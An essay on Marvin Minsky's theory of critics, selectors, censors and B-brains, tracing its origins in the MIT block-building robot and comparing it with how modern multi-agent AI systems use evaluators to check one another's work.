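# Minsky's Critics and Selectors, and the Supervision of Modular AI Agents

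## Why a system with many methods needs something to choose among them

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From the early 1970s he developed a theory that the mind has many methods of thinking and no master method. In this theory, processes called "critics" identify what kind of trouble the mind is in, and processes called "selectors" switch it to a method suited to that trouble. He presented the theory in two books for general readers, *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006). Engineers now build similar software, in which several AI programs divide up a task and others check the results. People disagree about how much Minsky influenced this software. It also shares a problem that his theory left open, which is how to catch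 the critics' own mistakes.

### The block-building robot

In the late 1960s, Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer and tried to make the machine copy structures of children's building blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some used touch sensors in the fingertips to verify that a block was where the camera had located it, and others checked at every step that the planned movement had happened. He credits this work, more than anything the group had learned about psychology, with leading to his ideas about societies of mind.

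Vision was a large part of the difficulty. Minsky (1996) recounts in *Smart Machines* that each researcher began by developing one method. One approach was to find the edges of a block and piece them together into an outline, but other blocks hid some of the edges, poor contrast obscured others, and some lines were decoration on a surface. Another was to find the surfaces by their texture and shading, which worked sometimes but never dependably. The group concluded that no single method would be enough. The robot also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to be looking at.

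Minsky thought the usual programming practice of picking the best method and removing its bugs was a mistake for any program that has to work in the real world, because people sooner or later use the program in a new setting, where new bugs appear. His view also went against an established view of problem solving. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be a "single personality" that carries a single context around with it, much as an explorer would.

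Combining the methods caused its own problems. Patrick Winston, a member of the robot group, described them in a working paper, *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* (1971). The group had first hoped to arrange its programs in a fixed chain. One would turn the camera's readings into a line drawing, the next would keep that drawing in usable form, and the rest would divide it into separate objects, work out their relations, positions and sizes, and plan the arm's movements. The chain did not work. Winston attributed this to the size of the job, which made an error likely somewhere even with very good modules. For example, if seven modules each succeed nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

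Winston proposed instead a looser organisation in which one module could challenge another's results. He wrote that such a system needs good methods and enough knowledge about them "to judge when they are inappropriate". The robot already did this in a simple way. Its line-finding program often missed the faint line between two surfaces of similar brightness. A missing line merges two regions of the drawing into one, and the merged region often has a dent in its outline. So one program, which Winston called a critic, looked for dented regions. When it found one, a specialist program for bricks worked out where a line might be missing, and a third program inspected that strip of the camera image closely. The inspection could be slow and thorough because it covered so little of the scene. If the object really had a dented outline, the inspection found no line and the drawing stayed the same.

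A sceptic could say that all this reflects the computers of 1970 more than the nature of minds. dyb, in the blog essay *Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, argues that people who could not compute perception in real time had to combine programs that made up for one another's weaknesses, and that stacking blocks is now a weekend project. This seems fair about vision, since the failure of two early methods does not prove that no single method could ever detect a block. Winston's point about compounding errors is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how many steps rely on one another, not on the machine's speed.

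A commenter in the online discussion thread *Revisiting Minsky's Society of Mind in 2025* (2025) raised a related doubt, that Minsky's scheme conflicts with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which is that search and learning have done better than hand-built knowledge. Another replied that Sutton's lesson concerns how to produce an intelligent system, while Minsky's theory concerns the structure of the finished one. That reply seems right, at least on this point, because training could in principle produce a collection of specialised methods, and a way of choosing among them, without anyone designing either.

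### Working on a problem and managing the work

Running all of a system's methods at once fails as a general policy. One reason, which Minsky (2005) gives in a draft of *The Emotion Machine*, is that active processes conflict. A body cannot walk and run at the same time, or move in two directions. Running every method can also be slow, as the robot's line inspection shows. A system could instead try its methods in a fixed order, but it would still need a way to detect that the current one has failed.

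Suppose you are looking for a friend in a crowded railway station by comparing the faces you see with your memory of hers. When you realise that the faces are too far away to make out and decide to watch for her walk instead, you are managing your work on the problem. That decision does not itself locate her, and it depends on a different kind of knowledge, about when faces are a good guide. Minsky makes a similar point using the recognition of friends by voice, posture, gait or hair colour. He argues that people rarely perfect any one method, and instead learn when each tends to work or fail.

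*The Society of Mind* gives this managerial knowledge a large part in how children develop. Papert's Principle, as Minsky named it, holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new "administrative" ways to use what one already knows. Minsky (1988) illustrates this in *Papert's Principle* with a child judging which of two things is more. A process called Tall responds to greater height, and a process called Thin responds to narrower width. An administrator above them, called Appearance, answers "more" when Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. When both are active, it gives no answer and another part of the mind decides. Appearance only decides when the evidence from Tall or Thin should count.

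### Mental agents and AI agents

Tall and Thin are examples of what *The Society of Mind* calls agents. The book's *Prologue* defines a mental agent as a process inside a mind that can do only a simple thing "that needs no mind or thought at all", and attributes intelligence to the way such agents join together. Singh compares a mental agent in scale to a subroutine, a small reusable piece of a computer program. A group of agents that together do something more complex is an agency. In this theory, all mental activity consists of turning agents on and off.

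A K-line, one type of agent in the 1986 book, turns on a particular set of other agents, usually a set that was active when the mind last solved a similar problem. Singh notes that in *The Emotion Machine*, which Minsky was then still writing, K-lines became selectors for whole emotional states. The later book also replaces the word "agent" with "resource", which covers anything from a reflex to a body of knowledge. A set of active resources amounts to a Way to Think, such as planning, reasoning by analogy or asking for help. On this view, anger is another such set, with resources for speed and force turned on and caution turned off.

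Minsky changed his approach along with his vocabulary. In the 2025 discussion thread, a reader posted part of a 2004 exchange with Minsky. The reader had found it hard to see how anyone could implement the earlier book. Minsky agreed, and said the new book came from fifteen years of trying to fix this by replacing a "bottom-up" approach with "top-down" ideas. His underlying argument stayed the same. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement as he was finishing *The Emotion Machine*, he said that any one way of thinking gets stuck on some kinds of problem, so a mind has to switch, and its parts need to detect when they are doing badly.

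Engineers today use "agent" in a different sense from Minsky's, and explaining it requires some basic terms of machine learning. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great many examples to predict the next piece of text. It writes by predicting one piece after another, and further training shapes it to follow instructions.

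An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and responding to the results. Today it is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Psychologists had earlier explained animal learning in much the same terms. In *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) criticised that theory as an account of human thought. He argued that random trials would take far too long to find the long sequences of dependent steps that hard problems require, and that a person who had to learn by trial and error that cars are dangerous would probably not survive.

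An AI agent is much larger than one of Minsky's mental agents. One commenter in the discussion thread argued that the two are opposites, since Minsky composed mindless parts into vast hierarchies, whereas current designs take parts that are already intelligent and organise them very simply. According to Singh, Minsky and Papert also regarded their agents as too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, while AI agents built on language models can send each other paragraphs of English. The contrast is real, but it shows less than the commenter supposed, because a collection of capable programs can still need something that detects problems and changes which program does what.

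### Three meanings of "critic"

The meaning of "critic" has also changed over time. Suppose an AI agent is trying to repair a faulty program and has just failed the same test for the third time.

A critic in Minsky's sense would recognise the type of problem, which is that the agent is repeating one kind of repair, perhaps because it has misread what the program is supposed to do. Such a critic is diagnostic, and its output is useful because it points towards a remedy, such as going back to the instructions. Minsky argues that knowing you are stuck is not enough, and that you will do better if you can identify the particular kind of obstacle, since that helps you select a more suitable Way to Think. Winston's check for dented regions was a very modest diagnostic critic, because a dent suggested one specific fault, a missing line.

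In reinforcement learning, a "critic" is a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a state or an action. If a successful repair earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, this value critic might give the agent's current state a value of 0.2. A system can use that number to tell that things are going badly and to compare one course of action with another, but not to identify the cause of the trouble.

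With language models, a critic is usually a model that judges another model's output, in writing or with a score. "Evaluator" is a more exact word. An evaluator shown the failed repair might write that the code mishandles empty files, or give the repair 3 out of 10. It does part of the job Minsky had in mind for a critic when its comments include a diagnosis, but not when it gives only a score. Either way, its judgment has no effect until another part of the system acts on it.

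### Testing the word "precursor"

Writers who notice these likenesses often say Minsky foresaw current AI. *Revisiting Minsky's Society of Mind in 2025* (suthakamal, 2025) credits him with anticipating the need for oversight among agents. In the thread of the same name, suthakamal added that current multi-agent designs are "effectively operationalizing his insights". Another participant suspected that the essay was crediting old work with new and quite different ideas. Both argued from resemblance, which cannot settle the question, since engineers who face the same problem may well arrive at the same design.

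A later design can stand in one of three relations to Minsky's:

- **Descent:** the designers build on Minsky, taking a mechanism or a design decision from his work.
- **Acknowledged parallel:** the designers cite Minsky, for instance as an early statement of a similar idea, without building on him.
- **Independent convergence:** the designers reach a similar arrangement from other starting points.

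A design's citations and its designers' stated motives are the evidence for how it is related to Minsky's work. A reference in an introduction shows that the designers knew of Minsky, but to claim descent we also need some indication that the design would have been different without him.

By this test, *The Society of Mind* descends from the block-building robot project, because Minsky says so. Whether his critics descend from Winston's is less clear. The two men worked in the same laboratory, and their critics share a name and do a similar job. But Minsky credits the robot work as a whole, and Singh quotes an early paper in which Minsky mentions "critics" alongside "censors" and describes "almost Freudian agencies for self-discipline". Minsky may have taken the word "critic" from the robot work, from psychoanalysis, or from ordinary English.

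A citation is stronger evidence of influence than a missing citation is of independence, because an engineer can pick up ideas from a popular book through a lecture or a colleague and never cite it. When designers give other reasons for their choices and do not mention Minsky, it is reasonable to conclude that they reached similar ideas independently, though a later statement from them could overturn that conclusion.

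## What critics and selectors do in Minsky's model

In *Thinking*, the draft of chapter 7 of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) describes a "critic-selector" model of the mind. Each critic recognises only one type of problem. When it has enough evidence that the mind faces such a problem, it tries to use a selector to activate a suitable Way to Think.

In Minsky's view, people need critics and selectors mainly when they are in trouble. While a task goes well, each small obstacle changes a person's thinking only slightly, and they hardly notice. Critics make larger changes when a serious obstacle persists.

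### One cycle of the model

*Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) traces one such change in a simulated robot. Two robots, Blue and Pink, share a virtual world of sticks and blocks. Blue has built a tower two blocks high and wants to add a third.

Blue reaches for a block but can't get to it, even with its arm fully extended. A critic detects that the current method has completely failed, so Blue looks for another. A second critic then detects that Blue has no easy way to reach the block from where it stands. This diagnosis is more useful because it suggests that Blue should stop looking for better ways to move its arm. A selector switches Blue from thinking about distances and arm positions to a social way of thinking, for getting help. Blue now considers whether Pink is near enough to reach the block, whether Pink wants the block for itself, and how much trouble the favour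 would be for Pink. Blue then tells Pink that it can't reach the block, and points.

Singh and colleagues wrote this trace as a plan for a program they were still developing, so it illustrates the model but does not test it. Singh's program EM-ONE came later.

Minsky's draft gives five sample rules for responding to a problem. If the problem is familiar, the mind looks for an analogy with an earlier one, and if it is unfamiliar, the mind describes it in a new way. If the problem still seems too difficult, the mind divides it into parts, and if it seems too complex, the mind works on a simpler problem instead. When nothing else works, the mind asks someone for help. The draft also lists eighteen Ways to Think, which include trying to prove that the problem has no solution and then looking for a flaw in the proof, and imagining what someone better at such things would do and then doing it.

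Critics also affect what a person sees. In one of Minsky's examples, a woman called Joan gives up on a report, wanders through her house and straightens an untidy stack of books without reading them. Minsky suggests that her most active critics at that moment are concerned with tidiness, so she sees the books as untidy objects and ignores their contents.

### Critics compared with plain reactions

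Minsky's rules for thinking have the same if-then form as a reflex. In a simple reaction, the "if" describes the outside world or the body, and the "then" is an action. Singh and colleagues give the examples of moving to a quieter place after hearing a loud noise and following the smell of food when hungry. In the rules for thinking, the "if" describes how work on a problem is going, and the "then" changes the method. For example, a rule may lead you to divide the problem into parts, which doesn't solve it by itself but changes what you do next.

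Critics can also make up for a weakness of plain reactions, which is that most rules have exceptions. Minsky gives the example of a wristwatch, which usually tells you the time, but not if it has stopped. Suppose a man always leaves for his train when his watch shows ten past eight. One day the watch has stopped at that time, and he reaches the platform long after the train has gone. He could add an exception to his rule for stopped watches, another for slow watches, and so on without end. One of the critics in Minsky's draft would cover all these cases. It only has to compare the result the man expected from his action with what happened, and if they differ, it calls for a different way to predict.

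Minsky divides mental activity into six levels, and he notes that at the lowest levels critics and selectors become the same as the ifs and thens of simple reactions. Singh and colleagues accordingly call even the rule about loud noises a "reactive critic". At the higher levels, Minsky says, a critic tends to engage so many resources that nobody could distinguish it from a Way to Think. The model is therefore clearest at the middle levels, where a fairly small process recognises a type of trouble and a larger one takes over.

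### When several critics respond at once

In any system of if-then rules, several conditions may hold at once. Minsky lists four policies for such cases. The mind could follow the critic with the highest priority, the one that responds most strongly, or the one that gives the most specific advice. Or it could let the critics compete in some kind of marketplace.

In bracketed notes in the draft, Minsky names sources for three of these policies. His source for priority is the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. GPS compared its current situation with its goal and worked on the most difficult kind of difference first. His source for strength is Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition design that Oliver Selfridge presented in the same period. In Pandemonium, many simple processes called "demons" each look for one pattern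 and "shout" more loudly the better it matches, and a decision demon picks the loudest. For specific advice, Minsky gives only the surname Raphael, presumably meaning the AI researcher Bertram Raphael.

These notes are good evidence that the policies descend from earlier programs. GPS may have influenced Minsky's model more broadly, because it also had a table that linked each kind of difference to the operations likely to reduce it, much like a critic paired with a selector. However, the draft cites GPS at this point only for the priority rule, and a difference in GPS leads to the next step within a single method, whereas a critic can replace the method.

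Much can depend on the policy. Suppose Maya is planning the seating for a wedding with eighty guests. She wants to seat couples together, seat siblings together, and separate people who have quarrelled. Each time she fixes a breach of one rule, she breaks another. Three critics respond, with strengths on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the critic detects | Method it calls for | Priority | Strength | Advice |
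|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is due at the printer this evening | Ask another person for help | Highest | 0.4 | Vague: "ask somebody" |
| There are too many guests and rules to keep in mind | Work on a simpler problem | Lowest | 0.9 | Fairly specific: "plan for half the guests first" |
| Satisfying one rule makes another harder to satisfy | Take the rules in the opposite order | Middle | 0.6 | Very specific: "separate the quarrels first, and seat couples last" |

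Maya asks for help if she follows priority, works on a simpler problem if she follows strength, and reverses the order of the rules if she follows specific advice. The result of a marketplace would depend on its rules, which Minsky leaves to a later chapter. In one possible version, critics would earn credit when their advice worked and spend it to compete for control, so a critic with a good record could beat one that merely responded strongly.

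Minsky expects such simple policies to work in simple cases and fail in more complex ones. He does not argue the point at length, but the example suggests two reasons. One is that each of the first three policies uses a single property of the critics and ignores what has already happened. If Maya reverses the order and fails, the advice to reverse it will still be the most specific, so she will get it again. The other is that all the critics that respond may be wrong, in which case no way of choosing among them will help.

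Minsky therefore adds higher-level critics, which recognise bad choices among the lower-level ones. If too many critics respond, the mind should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few respond, it should describe it more abstractly. If important resources conflict, it should look for the cause. After a series of failures, it should switch to a different set of critics. A critic that applies the last rule is a metacritic, meaning one that responds to the state of the thinking and chooses which other critics run.

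Suppose Maya follows the advice to describe her problem in more detail, and writes down who was involved in each failure. Every failure involves Bob, his wife Ann and her brother Carl, who has quarrelled with Bob. Her rules seat Bob with Ann and Ann with Carl, but put Bob and Carl at different tables. No seating plan can satisfy all three rules, so she has to drop one. Dropping a rule was not among the original critics' suggestions. Reversing the order could not have worked, and planning for half the guests might have left out one of these three people and hidden the cause.

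Singh and colleagues described a different way to settle conflicts, in which all the critics that recognise something become active together but only one selector is chosen. The simplest method adds up the strengths of the critics behind each selector and picks the selector with the highest total. In Maya's case this gives the same answer as following the strongest critic, because each selector has only one critic behind it. The answer would change if a fourth critic detected, with strength 0.6, that Maya does not know enough about the quarrels, and also supported asking another person for help. Asking for help would then score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and beat the simpler problem at 0.9. Singh and colleagues also proposed a more sophisticated version, in which each Way to Think contains a learning device that records which critics and selectors were most useful in which contexts. The choice can also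 depend on the system's goal. A system that is trying to learn may try something new at random, while one that is trying to solve a problem will choose whatever is most likely to succeed.

Minsky mentions in a note that several selectors could become active at once and conflict, just as critics do. Allowing only one selector to win also avoids this problem.

### How many critics should be active

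In Minsky's model, a mind can also go wrong by having too many or too few critics active, even if each is sound. If the same set of critics is always active, a person keeps returning to one approach, because those critics switch her back after each attempt to change. If too many are active, she keeps finding flaws to repair and finishes nothing important. If all of them are off, nothing seems wrong to her, and Minsky suggests that this happens in some mystical experiences.

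People may sometimes turn critics off for good reason. In *From Pain to Suffering*, the draft of chapter 3, Minsky (2005) describes a procedure for approaching a new problem. You first turn most critics off and think of things you could do, without worrying how well they might work. Then you turn many critics on, examine those ideas sceptically, and pursue one that looks promising until a critic detects that you have stopped making progress. Minsky conjectures that people often go through these phases too quickly to notice.

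Minsky is less clear about what controls the critics. In chapter 7 he argues that control must not be too centralised, because people must be able to concentrate and still respond to emergencies. In chapter 3 he asks whether critics work independently or under special managers, and how many have critics of their own "to scold them for poor performances", but he does not answer these questions there. Higher-level critics are part of an answer, but they can make mistakes too.

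### Correctors, suppressors and censors

Some critics prevent mistakes instead of finding a better method. In chapter 3 of the draft, Minsky distinguishes several kinds, using the example of a hand and a flame. A corrector warns you that your hand is already moving towards the flame, and the warning may come too late. A suppressor vetoes the movement while you are still considering it. A censor acts even earlier, so the idea of putting your finger in the flame never occurs to you. Minsky adds a "self-controller", which recognises that you are failing to carry out a plan because you keep changing your mind.

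In the draft, Minsky counts all of these as critics because each learns to recognise a particular kind of mistake. Their effects differ from those of a diagnostic critic, which leads to another method. A suppressor, for example, may simply block an action and leave you to find an alternative. The distinction is not strict, since Minsky allows that a suppressor could also prompt you to use a debugging technique.

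Minsky had worked out the difference between suppressors and censors much earlier, in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980). Sigmund Freud believed that mental censors keep forbidden wishes out of consciousness, and Minsky extended Freud's idea to faulty reasoning. A child who reasons that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, will conclude that ten is nearly a hundred. Each step looks reasonable, and Minsky doubted that any simple rule of logic could determine where the child should stop. He thought that people instead accumulate many private censors against patterns of thought that have failed them.

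Minsky described two ways to stop a bad idea. One is to wait until it occurs and then suppress it, which is easy to begin but does not prevent the idea from coming back. The other is to recognise its precursors, the states of mind that usually come before it. This requires a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory of what the censor has learned. But once the censor recognises a precursor, stopping the idea is fairly easy, because a precursor usually leads to several options and the censor can block one and leave the others.

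*The Society of Mind* describes the drawbacks of suppressors and censors. According to its section *Suppressors*, it is inefficient to wait until the mind reaches an undesirable state and then go back. A censor saves this time by steering thought in an acceptable direction, but it needs more memory. As Minsky argues in *Censors*, the further back a censor acts, the more ways there are to reach the state it is supposed to prevent. If each state of mind can follow from three others, a censor that acts one step early has to recognise three states, and one that acts two steps early has to recognise nine. At ten steps the number is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. So a mind also needs a positive plan, because it could not solve complex problems just by blocking every wrong turn in advance.

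In the 1980 paper, Minsky argues that it is hardly ever worth changing a general method to fix one particular error. Instead of correcting the process that went wrong, a mind can add a censor. He imagines a child who wants his brother's toy and grabs it. The child's parents should stop him, but he must not learn never to take things he wants, or he would become helpless. A censor for this one situation leaves the general method as it was. A programmer in one of the dialogues in chapter 3 explains that programmers often treat old code in a similar way, leaving it alone because every attempt to improve it may introduce new faults.

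The drawback is that a censor's mistakes are hard to detect. If a suppressor wrongly blocks an idea, you can come back to it because you have already had it, whereas a censor stops the idea from occurring to you, so you have nothing to reconsider. Minsky says that a censor can work so well that you don't know it is there, and in *Humor and Censorship*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, he suggests that censors even shut off thoughts about themselves. He also accepts that some experts have learned so many ways for a project to fail that they can hardly explore new ideas. But the model includes no reliable way for these experts to find out which of their censors are mistaken.

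Minsky's explanation of how censors learn is more speculative. He proposed that laughter stops a person from continuing a bad line of thought and holds that thought in memory long enough for a censor to learn from it. This would explain why a joke is less funny the second time, since a censor now recognises it. But people keep enjoying jokes about sex, which the theory does not easily explain. To account for this, Minsky suggested that the censors for that subject may learn slowly, but he offered little evidence for this added assumption.

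### How a mind learns new critics

Minsky thinks it is often a mistake to give the last step the credit for solving a difficult problem, as people tend to do. The answer will be useful only if the same problem comes up again, whereas the strategy that made it easier to find may help with many other problems. In chapter 7 he advises asking what prevented you from finding the answer earlier. You could then remember the strategy by creating a new critic that recognises this type of problem and connecting it to a selector for that strategy.

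Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier choices deserve credit for a result. Minsky (2005), in *Resourcefulness*, the draft of chapter 8, illustrates it with board games. Recording the moves that won a chess game helps little, because the same positions are unlikely to occur again. He quotes Newell, who doubted in the 1950s that "win, lose or draw" contained enough information for a program to learn from a whole game. A rough calculation supports Newell. A result with three possible values provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A player who makes forty moves, with about thirty legal options each time, makes choices worth about 40 × log₂ 30, or roughly 196, bits. A program therefore cannot tell from the result alone which choices were good. Newell's solution was to learn from the subgoals reached along the way, and Minsky's is to credit the method that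 produced the subgoals as well.

Chapter 8 describes how a new critic and its selector might form. The selector is a new K-line for the resources you used on the problem. Minsky borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Kenneth Haase. Before repairing a bicycle, you cover your hands in red paint, so every tool you use gets a red mark. The next time, you pick up the red tools. But some of the tools you used may have made things worse, so a good selector should include only the resources that helped.

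The new critic has to recognise when to use this selector, and choosing the right features is difficult. A critic that requires every feature of the original problem will probably never respond again, while one that requires too few will respond to problems that have little in common with the original. Maya could learn that Bob should not sit near Carl, but that would be no use at her next event. A better critic would respond whenever fixing a violation of one rule repeatedly breaks another, and would lead her to list who or what was involved in each failure. It should not depend on the event being a wedding or on the number of guests.

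She could go further back and credit whatever made her stop and describe the problem. Minsky recommends this because earlier choices may apply even more widely. A student in one of the draft's dialogues objects that the process will never end, since some earlier choice will always have led to the one that gets the credit. Minsky agrees that there is no clear limit. He suggests that the search may end when a critic detects that it has taken too long, and the mind then adopts whatever seems best. This ends the search but does not ensure that the right choice gets the credit.

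New critics can also be dangerous, especially those that affect large decisions. Singh and colleagues planned for the lower layers of their system to learn quickly and the upper layers slowly. They reasoned that a bad reflex is seldom fatal, while faulty logic in the upper layers could lead a robot to drive off a cliff because that was the fastest route.

### The case of Elliot

Minsky tests the model against a patient named Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error*. Elliot had lost parts of his frontal lobes during an operation to remove a brain tumour. He still seemed intelligent, but he could no longer organise his work. When he had to sort documents, he might spend a whole day carefully reading one of them, or trying to decide whether to sort them by name, subject, size, date or weight. In a passage Minsky quotes, Damasio says Elliot was carrying out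 one step of the task "too well", at the expense of its overall purpose.

Elliot also showed almost no emotion. In many hours of conversation with him, Damasio saw no sadness, impatience or frustration, even at repetitive questions. The damage included connections to the amygdala, a part of the brain that many researchers associate with the control of emotion. Damasio suggested that reduced emotion and feeling might have contributed to Elliot's failures in making decisions.

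Minsky considers the opposite explanation, that Elliot's trouble with decisions explains his lack of emotion. He suggests that the damage mainly affected some of Elliot's critics, or their connections, which had set off the large changes in thinking that people recognise as emotions. On this account, Elliot could no longer choose which emotional state to use without those critics, so he lost both his ability to decide and much of his emotional life.

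Some details fit this explanation well. One critic in Minsky's draft recognises indecision and calls for a method that worked on a similar problem. Another recognises that achieving a subgoal has not served the larger goal. A person who had lost both might well spend a day on a single document. Minsky's model also implies that someone whose critics stopped working would get stuck in one emotional state, which would fit Elliot's unvarying calm.

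But Elliot's case doesn't show which reading is right. He lost both abilities after the same operation, so either loss might have caused the other, or the damage might have caused each one separately. The reversal also depends partly on Minsky's definitions. He treats emotional states as Ways to Think that critics activate, so on his account losing critics should reduce a person's emotions. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to restore one ability without the other. Elliot should make better decisions once his feelings return if Damasio is right, but if Minsky is right, restoring those feelings by a route that bypasses the critics need not help him decide.

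### Whether "problem type" explains anything

This model relies heavily on critics being able to recognise types of problem. A sceptic could object that this only renames what we wanted to explain. For example, one rule is that a familiar problem calls for an analogy. But two problems can look quite different and still have the same solution, and noticing that takes intelligence. Minsky says that reasoning by analogy works if you have good ways to tell which similarities are most relevant. If a critic can already do this, it does most of the difficult work, and the model does not explain how. The explanation would be circular if we could identify "problems that need an analogy" only by observing that people solved them with one.

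This objection is much stronger against some critics than others. A program only has to compare its recent steps and count repetitions to recognise that it has tried the same thing several times. It needs a prediction and a record of what happened to recognise that an action had an unexpected result. Winston's check for dented regions was just as definite. In these cases we can describe what the critic detects without mentioning the remedy, and the detection is easier than the original problem. But Minsky also lists critics that recognise that a conclusion needs more evidence, or that a person has missed a good opportunity. Judging this may be as hard as solving the original problem.

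Singh and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2004, when they wrote that many of their critics and Ways to Think were still "pre-formal English statements" and that they were working on more precise versions. Until someone writes the precise version of a critic, its name is a placeholder for an explanation. The names may still be useful, since they divide one large question about intelligence into many smaller ones. People can find out whether the smaller questions are easier only by trying to build the critics.

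Minsky also admits that nobody has a systematic catalogue of the types of problems people most often face. He calls such a catalogue an important goal for both people and computing machines, and offers his own lists only as examples. He says much the same about Ways to Think, which he believes both AI and psychology should try to classify.

In a note he mentions one attempt, a rule-based theory of thinking called Soar, which Newell helped to develop. As Minsky summarises it, Soar recognises four types of obstacle, or "impasse". Either no rules apply, or several apply and no higher-level rule can choose among them, or the higher-level rules conflict, or all of them have failed. These types are precise enough for a program to detect, and they avoid most of the sceptic's objection. However, they describe the state of the rules and give little information about the cause of the trouble. Maya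 could learn from them that her rules for choosing a method conflict, but not that three of her guests make the seating plan impossible. Minsky's critics are meant to diagnose more of the cause, which makes most of them harder to define.

Singh and colleagues defend long, untidy lists by arguing that anything with as many abilities as human common sense will need a great many specific skills, much as a modern computer needs thousands of small programs. That is a reasonable argument for having many critics, but it does not show which ones a mind needs. Without a catalogue of those, a designer cannot check a set of critics for gaps in advance, and may discover a missing one only when the system meets a kind of trouble that none of its critics can recognise.

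## Supervision by a second system: B-brains and the six levels

The critics in Minsky's model respond to how a person's thinking is going, so they need some way to detect it. Minsky had proposed a way to do this in 1986, in section 6.4 of *The Society of Mind*, "B-Brains". He divides a brain into two parts, A and B. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world. The B-brain's connect only to the A-brain, so B can detect and change what happens in A.

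Minsky lists five patterns that B might learn to recognise, each with a response.

| What B detects in A | What B does |
|---|---|
| A seems to be repeating itself | Stops A and makes it do something else |
| A seems disordered and confused | Inhibits that activity |
| A does something B considers good | Makes A remember it |
| A is occupied with too much detail | Makes A take a higher-level view |
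| A is not specific enough | Focuses A on lower-level details |

Most of these rules resemble the pairs of critics and selectors in Minsky's later book. The rule about remembering differs because it affects what A learns, not which method it uses now. It also requires B to have some standard of what is good, and Minsky doesn't explain where that standard comes from. He suggests that B could experiment with A, much as A experiments with objects, and so learn to predict and control what A does.

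### How much B needs to know

Minsky claims that B can be useful even if it has no concept of what A's activities mean in the outside world. He compares it to a counsellor, a psychologist or a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding every detail of the client's profession. According to the book's definition of a B-brain, which Nygren reproduces in *Glossary of Terms*, B need not understand how the A-brain works or the problems that A is working on.

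The claim that B need not know how A works is plausible. In *16.7 EXPLOITATION*, another section of the book, Minsky argues that every part of a mind uses other parts while knowing only what they seem to do. For example, an agent called Thirst can connect water with cups but relies on other agents to find a cup and reach for it. Thirst does have a standard of success, however, which is getting water. A management consultant has one too, because even if she knows nothing about making tyres, she knows that the firm wants to make money and can ask the managers what else they want.

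B has less information than the consultant. In *Consciousness*, the draft of chapter 4 of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) compares B to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. B receives A's descriptions of the world without knowing what they mean. Yet Minsky wrote in 1986 that B might learn to tell when A was failing to achieve its goals without knowing what they were.

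This does seem possible in some cases. In the draft, a student who has misplaced his glasses keeps searching the same shelf until a silent voice suggests that he look somewhere else. A B-brain could produce that suggestion without any concept of glasses or shelves, and without knowing where A should look next. It would only have to detect that A had repeated the same search several times.

### The column of numbers

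Minsky also notes that B may interfere by mistake when A is adding a long column of numbers, because A appears to be trapped in a loop. He suggests this could explain why people used to more variety find it hard to concentrate on such work and complain of boredom.

Suppose the column has forty numbers and begins 7, 4, 9, 2. A reads a number, adds it to a running total, and moves down to the next. Now suppose A can no longer move down, so it keeps reading the 7.

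| Cycle | Total when A works properly | Numbers left | Total when A is stuck | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 39 | 7 | 39 |
| 2 | 11 | 38 | 14 | 39 |
| 3 | 20 | 37 | 21 | 39 |
| 4 | 22 | 36 | 28 | 39 |

If B can detect only which mental agents are active, it receives the same signal in both cases: read, add, move, read, add, move. So it must interrupt both or neither, however well it has learned. The running total would not help much either, because it grows in both cases. The count of numbers left does distinguish them, but B would need to know to watch this count and that it should fall.

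B could detect one kind of useless loop without knowing anything about the task. If A's next state depends only on its present state, and A returns to exactly an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. But B would need access to A's complete state to be sure of this, and even then it would miss the fault in the example, because the stuck adder's total keeps growing and so it never returns to an earlier state.

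B's mistakes matter more because much of what people do, including walking, chewing and typing, is usefully repetitive. Suppose A is doing something useful in ninety of every hundred long stretches of repetition. A B-brain that interrupts all hundred will catch the ten failures but also disturb ninety useful activities. That might be acceptable if each interruption took only a second's thought, but some would do much more harm. A student in Minsky's draft imagines his B-brain telling him to stop halfway across a road because he has repeated the same leg movements more than a dozen times.

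### Permitting repetition that brings progress

Minsky had explored this problem in fiction. He and the science-fiction author Harry Harrison wrote *The Turing Option* (1992), a novel about a programmer called Brian who builds a robot called Robin. In two chapters left out of the published book, Minsky (1992) describes Brian's attempts to repair the robot's mind.

Brian asks Robin to fetch a few sheets of paper and explains that "a few" means a number close to three or four. Robin makes the same mistake as the child in Minsky's 1980 paper on jokes, reasoning that each number is close to the next, and decides to bring 99 sheets. Brian first tries to fix this by making the B-brain stop the A-brain from repeating itself. Robin then starts across the room but soon veers away and twists itself into stranger and stranger positions, because it has to find a new way to take every step.

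Brian realises that repetition is harmless as long as it brings progress towards a goal, so he decides to install a supervisor that permits it in those cases. His visitor, Ben, asks how he will define progress. Brian replies that it depends on the situation. Progress means getting closer to the destination for a robot going somewhere, or reducing the unpainted area for a robot painting a room. Ben asks whether this will require enormous amounts of knowledge. Brian agrees and says this is one reason human education takes so long.

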